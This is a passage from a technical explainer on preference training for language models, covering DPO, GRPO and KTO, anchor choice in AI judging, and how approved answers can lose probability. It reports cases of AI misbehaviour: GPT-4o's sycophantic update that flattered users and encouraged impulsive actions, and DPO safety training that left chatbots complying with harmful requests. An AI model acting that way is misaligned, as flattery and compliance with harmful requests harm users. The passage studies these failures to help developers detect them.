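A model that scores one answer at a time needs one call per answer. Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. Zhang and colleagues make all 120 comparisons for each car in each frame and use the share of wins as the reward. This is practical with a small image model but much less so with a language model that writes a long assessment for each comparison.

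Scoring answers can take fewer model calls than comparing them in pairs. For eight answers, Song and colleagues' IRPM needs eight scores, whereas RRM, a system they compared it with, matches each answer against four others, which takes 32 comparisons. In a test against another model that compares pairs, IRPM cut judging time from 560 to 210 seconds per training step. This saved 61 hours in total, though IRPM itself took 22 extra hours to train.

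*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reads a group of answers together, then scores and ranks them in a single reply. But as Song and colleagues point out, such scores can shift when the group changes, much as people's ratings depend on the other items in the set.

Xu and colleagues use an expensive judge only where it is likely to help. They trained a fast model on pairs from the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference and had it estimate how unfamiliar each new pair was. The fast model judges familiar pairs, and a stronger language model judges the rest. The stronger model can be much more accurate on hard pairs. On those in RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading Skywork reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

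Their fast model reads both answers together partly because uncertainty is hard to measure from scores learned from comparisons. A common approach is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. But adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons, so two models can give the same pair of answers very different scores with the same gap between them. The spread in their scores would then look like uncertainty when there is none.

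### Choosing one opponent

Another shortcut is to compare everything with a single fixed opponent, called an *anchor*. In popular tests of language models, an AI judge compares each model's answers with the anchor's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. AI judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 language models on 750 prompts. The researchers then checked how well using each model as the anchor reproduced the ranking based on all the pairs.

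With one judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. Using it put only about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. Using it put about 21 pairs in the wrong order and gave the poorest match with people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

An anchor that is too strong hides the differences between the other models. If o3 beats both model A and model B on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. A very weak anchor also hides these differences, because nearly every model beats it.

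This makes anchored tests less precise than they look. To detect that one model beats another 55% of the time, a test needs 617 prompts on which the two get different results against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of prompts separate a typical pair of models, so the test would need 1,372 prompts. With o3 Mini, the most informative anchor, 61% do, so it would need 1,012. Both numbers exceed the 750 prompts available. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models, and otherwise choosing a middling anchor.

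A reward model that compares every new answer with one reference answer would lose information in the same way. If the reference is excellent, all the ordinary answers lose, so the comparisons can't rank them.

### Which training suits which data

Pairwise training has done better when each prompt has many scored answers and the scores contain large shifts that the model can't predict from the prompt. This advantage applies to choosing between answers to the same prompt, which is all that regret measures. Because pairwise training uses only the differences between scores, it loses their overall level, which a developer needs to judge whether an answer is good enough.

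Training on scores has the clearest advantage when answers to the same prompt barely differ in the respect that matters. For example, a chatbot might refuse nearly every medical question and answer nearly every cooking question. Comparing its answers to the same question would rarely show whether refusing was a good idea, but scores from different questions might, if raters' standards were steady. The choice between scores and comparisons is less clear when each prompt has only a few scores.

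Whether people should give ratings or make choices is a separate question. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order of documents far better than their rubric scores did, but that result doesn't show which loss to use on a given set of scores. When a reward model has to judge only a few answers, having it read two at a time is probably worth the extra calls. With many answers, scoring them one at a time takes far fewer calls, and models like IRPM have made the drop in accuracy fairly small.

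A developer who has scores can use them to test which loss is better. Lee and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two losses and chose the mixture that best predicted score differences on prompts left out of training. In their simulation, the chosen mixture did about as well as the better loss whenever both kinds of answer appeared in the data. It did worse when one kind was missing, because the check relied on score differences between answers to the same prompt. The developer would then need to collect some answers of the missing kind.

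## How comparison-based training can make approved answers less likely

Training can make a language model less likely to give an answer that won its comparison. This can happen even if every judgment is correct and consistent, because some training methods use only the differences between answers. The robot, by contrast, stopped staying put because a weak reward lowered a high estimate.

### A lower loss and a less likely answer

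Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the policy that best balances reward against the usual penalty for leaving the starting model reveals the reward of each answer:

reward = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

Here β sets the size of that penalty. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss that developers can compute from the chatbot's own probabilities:

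loss = −ln σ(β × (change in ln P(preferred) − change in ln P(rejected)))

Both changes count from the starting model. With β = 0.1:

| | Change in ln P(preferred) | Change in ln P(rejected) | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| What developers hope for | +2 | −5 | 7 | 0.40 |
| What can happen instead | −2 | −9 | 7 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the preferred answer is about seven times less likely than before (e² is 7.4), and the rejected one is about 8,100 times less likely. The loss has improved exactly as much as in the row above. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) points out that shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount never changes the loss. As the gap widens, DPO also reduces the weight on this pair, from 0.5 to 0.33 and then towards zero, so later training on the pair can do little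 to raise the preferred answer's probability again.

Lowering the rejected answer's probability is often the easier way to widen the gap in log-probability between the two answers. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a preferred answer that starts at 40% and a rejected one at 10%. Raising the preferred answer to 100% would add only 0.9 to the gap, while cutting the rejected one to 1% adds 2.3. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so whatever the two answers lose goes to answers that nobody compared.

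### Why the two answers fall together

A language model uses the same parameters for both answers, so an update aimed at one also moves the other. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives an equation for this. DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down equally hard, so for a small step the equation becomes:

change in ln P(preferred) ∝ preferred answer's effect on itself − overlap

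change in ln P(rejected) ∝ overlap − rejected answer's effect on itself

The overlap is how much a push on one answer moves the other. Suppose the preferred answer's effect on itself is 4, the rejected answer's is 15, and the overlap is 6. The preferred answer then changes by 4 − 6 = −2 and the rejected answer by 6 − 15 = −9, as in the table. The preferred answer can fall only if the rejected one responds more strongly to training, for example because it is longer.

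Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To see where it goes, they trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
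|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |

(The second percentage reflects the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.)

The shift from "No" to "Yes" can be explained by how a language model represents words. Each word has a list of numbers, called a vector, and training raises words whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the first number records how affirmative a word is and the second records something else. "No", the preferred word, is (−3, 1), "Never", the rejected word, is (−4, 0), and "Yes" is (3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), which removes most of the negative meaning the two words share. Multiplying each word's numbers by the matching numbers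 in this difference and adding the results gives −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". Training therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another way for a winning answer to become less likely, one closer to what happened to the robot. A DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often than the model's current probabilities imply. Even an answer that wins a clear majority of its comparisons, say 70%, therefore becomes less likely if the model implies that it should win 80%. This correction is sensible if the model had already made the answer too likely.

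### When the choice is between two refusals

Razin and colleagues also tested displacement in safety training. They had two chatbots each write two answers per harmful request, and used another model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each chatbot on its own pairs with DPO, solely to make it refuse more. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell similarly on other prompts.

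More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. For these, DPO had to penalise one refusal to favour the other, although the labelling model had approved of both. Unlike a comparison, a good/bad label would have recorded that approval. Penalising refusals can't fully explain the lower refusal rate, though, because training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced it.

Razin and colleagues looked for the pairs responsible by scoring how similar the chatbot's internal representations of the two answers were. In a separate test on general-purpose data, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different similarity scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, while in the least similar groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these drops.

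Running DPO on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than using all the pairs with an extra term that rewards the preferred answer directly. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell when more were kept.

These chatbots had at most 8 billion parameters, and few developers would train on data that is mostly near-ties. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, so displacement may often be harmless there. It is riskier in mathematics, where few answers are correct, so the lost probability will more often go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning.

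### Keeping the preferred answer up

In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed *DPO-Positive*, which adds a penalty when the preferred answer's probability falls below its starting value. Cho and colleagues write the penalty as λ × β × (the fall in ln P(preferred)), subtracted inside the σ. In the opening example, ln P(preferred) fell by 2, so with λ = 5 the number inside σ drops from 0.7 to 0.7 − 5 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.3. The loss becomes 0.85, higher than before training.

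The penalty disappears once the preferred answer is back at its starting probability, and the method then becomes ordinary DPO. It can therefore keep lowering the rejected answer's probability while the preferred answer's stays the same. Cho and colleagues saw this on one prompt in a tiny artificial task.

Their own method, *Bounded DPO*, limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. In the loss, it replaces that answer's probability with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. An equal mixture can't fall below half the starting probability, so the rejected answer can add at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the gap. Any further increase has to come from making the preferred answer more likely. In the opening example, the loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.76.

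| Method | Preferred answers during training | Mathematics, small model | Following instructions, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell | 27.5% | 72.7% |
| DPO-Positive | Rose | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| DPO plus direct training on preferred answers | Rose to nearly 100% | 26.9% | 73.5% |
| Bounded DPO | Rose | 30.0% | 74.3% |

Cho and colleagues ran each method once, and the differences are small. Preventing displacement evidently doesn't guarantee much better performance. Adding a term that trains directly on the preferred answers kept their probability from falling but moved the model far from where it started. With common settings, this term pushes that probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

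Guo and colleagues instead constrain the answers that nobody compared. They treat all of these as one large answer and include it in the part of the loss that keeps the model near its starting point. This prevents the preferred and rejected answers from both losing probability without limit. In a test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, DPO's answers became much longer and won fewer comparisons as training went on, while length and win rate stayed steady with the new loss. A more targeted fix may also be possible, since *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens (words or parts of words).

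### One score in two groups

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is widely used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage from the group:

advantage = (score − group's average) / group's standard deviation

The same score of 0.7 can lead to very different updates:

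| Scores in the group | Average | Advantage of the first answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.85 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.40 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.7, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.7075 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the 0.7 is 0.15 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantage is −0.15 / 0.087 = −1.73. In the second, it is 0.3 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.173, which gives +1.73.

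The minus sign in the first row is usually what the developer wants. All four answers come from the same policy, and if that policy usually scores 0.9, making the 0.7 answer rarer raises the average. Subtracting the group's average also makes the updates less noisy. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that, without the division, this method pushes in the same direction as the leave-one-out method. The 0.7 answer's leave-one-out advantage is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and centring gives three-quarters of that, −0.15. So centring is a failure only if the developer wanted to keep every answer above some pass mark, or if the scores misrepresent which answers are better.

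A model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores, whether the answers are all excellent or all terrible. As the model masters its training problems, more of its groups contain only correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial answers with a score of 0 to such groups, which restores a fixed point of comparison. Adding one to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.33, and adding eight gives each +0.97. However, the paper finds that larger advantages don't lead to better performance.

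### Small gaps, outliers and noisy scores

In the third row of the table, a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.2. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that if one answer scores higher than all the others and the others are tied, its advantage is the square root of the number of other answers, however large the gap. Dividing by the standard deviation, not subtracting the average, removes the effect of the gap's size.

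The simplest fix is to stop dividing by the spread of scores within each group. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives the best answer in either group an advantage of 1.22. The paper's method subtracts the average and multiplies by a fixed 6, so the best answers get 3 and 0.3. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a variant called Dr. GRPO also drops the division, and it corrects a separate flaw that dilutes the penalty for long wrong answers. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses dividing instead by the spread across the whole batch of prompts, which gives groups with tiny differences little influence.

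One badly wrong score can make good answers look bad. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes reward models that occasionally produce extreme scores. Suppose four answers deserve 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, but the reward model gives one of the 0.4 answers a 4. The average rises from 0.4 to 1.3, and the best answer goes from 0.2 above average to 0.7 below it. Giving the outlier less weight after this calculation doesn't fix the problem, because the other good answers still count as below average. *STAR-GRPO* applies the weights when it calculates the centre and spread of the scores.

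Ordinary scoring errors can also reverse the sign of the advantage for answers near the average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often this happens. If a judge's random errors are as large as the true differences within a group of four answers, an answer one standard deviation above the average gets a negative advantage 12% of the time. An answer half a standard deviation above the average gets one 28% of the time.

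Penalties for length can also make correct answers less likely. Suppose four answers are all correct but one is 50% longer than average. Without a penalty, all the advantages are zero. With a penalty, the longest answer's reward falls below the average, so training makes that answer less likely. This is reasonable if the only goal is brevity, but a hard problem may need a long answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) limits the penalty so that it doesn't reverse the advantages of typical good answers. On a set of competition problems, its complete method scored 44.0% with 8,760 tokens per answer, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 for GRPO.

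### Correct answers that resemble wrong ones

A correct answer can lose probability under GRPO even if its own advantage is positive. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had three small models write eight solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. For each problem with both right and wrong solutions, they made one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how the probability of the right solutions changed. Many right solutions became only slightly more likely, and with one model a considerable share became less likely.

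The cause is similar to the one in DPO. GRPO applies the same penalty to every token of a wrong solution, so if a solution goes wrong only in the last line, training also penalises the correct steps before it. Gains were smallest when the wrong solutions were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same effect in models that learn to use a search tool.

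Deng and colleagues then ignored the wrong solutions and trained only on the right ones. The right solutions gained much more probability on most problems, but the resulting model scored 1.3% lower on average in tests. This supports the usual defence of making below-average answers less likely, and also shows that raising the probability of known correct answers is not enough by itself to improve test scores. It worked better to weaken the penalty only on the tokens in wrong solutions that most lowered the probability of right ones. This improved test scores for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

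### Approval without a rival answer

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train language models on single answers labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With its optional weights left out, KTO tries to increase these values:

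value of a good answer = σ(β × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(β × (z − r))

Here r is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, and z, KTO's reference point, is an estimate of the average change across the model's own answers. KTO subtracts z from r, whereas a baseline would be subtracted from the rating. A "good" label therefore always pushes the answer's probability up, and z affects only how strongly. The push is strongest when r equals z. With β = 0.1, it is 58% weaker when r and z differ by 20.

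Training on bad answers can still make a good answer less likely. In the opening example, with z fixed at 0, KTO's loss (1 minus the value, summed over both answers) falls from 1.00 to 0.84 when the good answer changes by −2 and the bad one by −9. The intended result, with changes of +2 and −5, gives only a slightly lower loss of 0.83. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, good and bad answers both become less likely.

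In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO generally did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on only one answer per prompt beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. On a set of school mathematics problems, another model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5%.

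These results show that a model can learn well from good/bad labels, but not how well people's own approval works as a signal. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels from comparisons by calling each winner good and each loser bad, an assumption they describe as naive. The worse of two excellent answers therefore counted as bad. Guo and colleagues also found a case in which KTO went wrong. Over a full training run, answers grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens on average and the win rate fell by 6.64%.

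### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the problem. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed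 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not show that the thumbs-up format was the cause. It published no test of the update that removed the thumbs data or replaced it with comparisons from the same users. Comparisons might not have helped, because OpenAI's trials before the release also looked at which of two answers users preferred, and the overall results were favourable. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like it.

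This is also the reverse of unlearning, because the training apparently made approved answers more likely. But users' approval was a poor guide to what was good for them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. It is reasonable to worry about letting momentary approval steer a model, but the same worry would apply equally to momentary preferences between two answers.

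### Tracking approved answers

The numbers that developers watch during training can improve while approved answers become less likely. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the log-probability of preferred answers rose briefly under DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000, although the model still met its target for the gap between preferred and rejected answers. A graph of the gap alone would not have shown this fall. DPO already computes both probabilities, so recording them separately takes almost no extra work.

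| Training | What can look fine | What to track as well |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The loss and the gap between the two answers | The log-probability of preferred answers |
| GRPO | The average score | The log-probability of correct answers before and after an update; the share of groups with equal scores; how often acceptable answers get negative advantages |
| KTO | The loss | The log-probabilities of good and bad answers, separately |
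| Rewards from user approval | The share of thumbs-up; users' choices between two answers | Tests for specific faults, such as flattery |

Developers should also run these checks on prompts that they left out of training, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement there too. A fall in an approved answer's log-probability is a reason to read what the chatbot now writes, but it isn't proof of harm, because the log-probability belongs to one exact wording and the chatbot may still say the same thing in other words. In the safety experiment, the refusal rate showed that the chatbots had started to comply with harmful requests.
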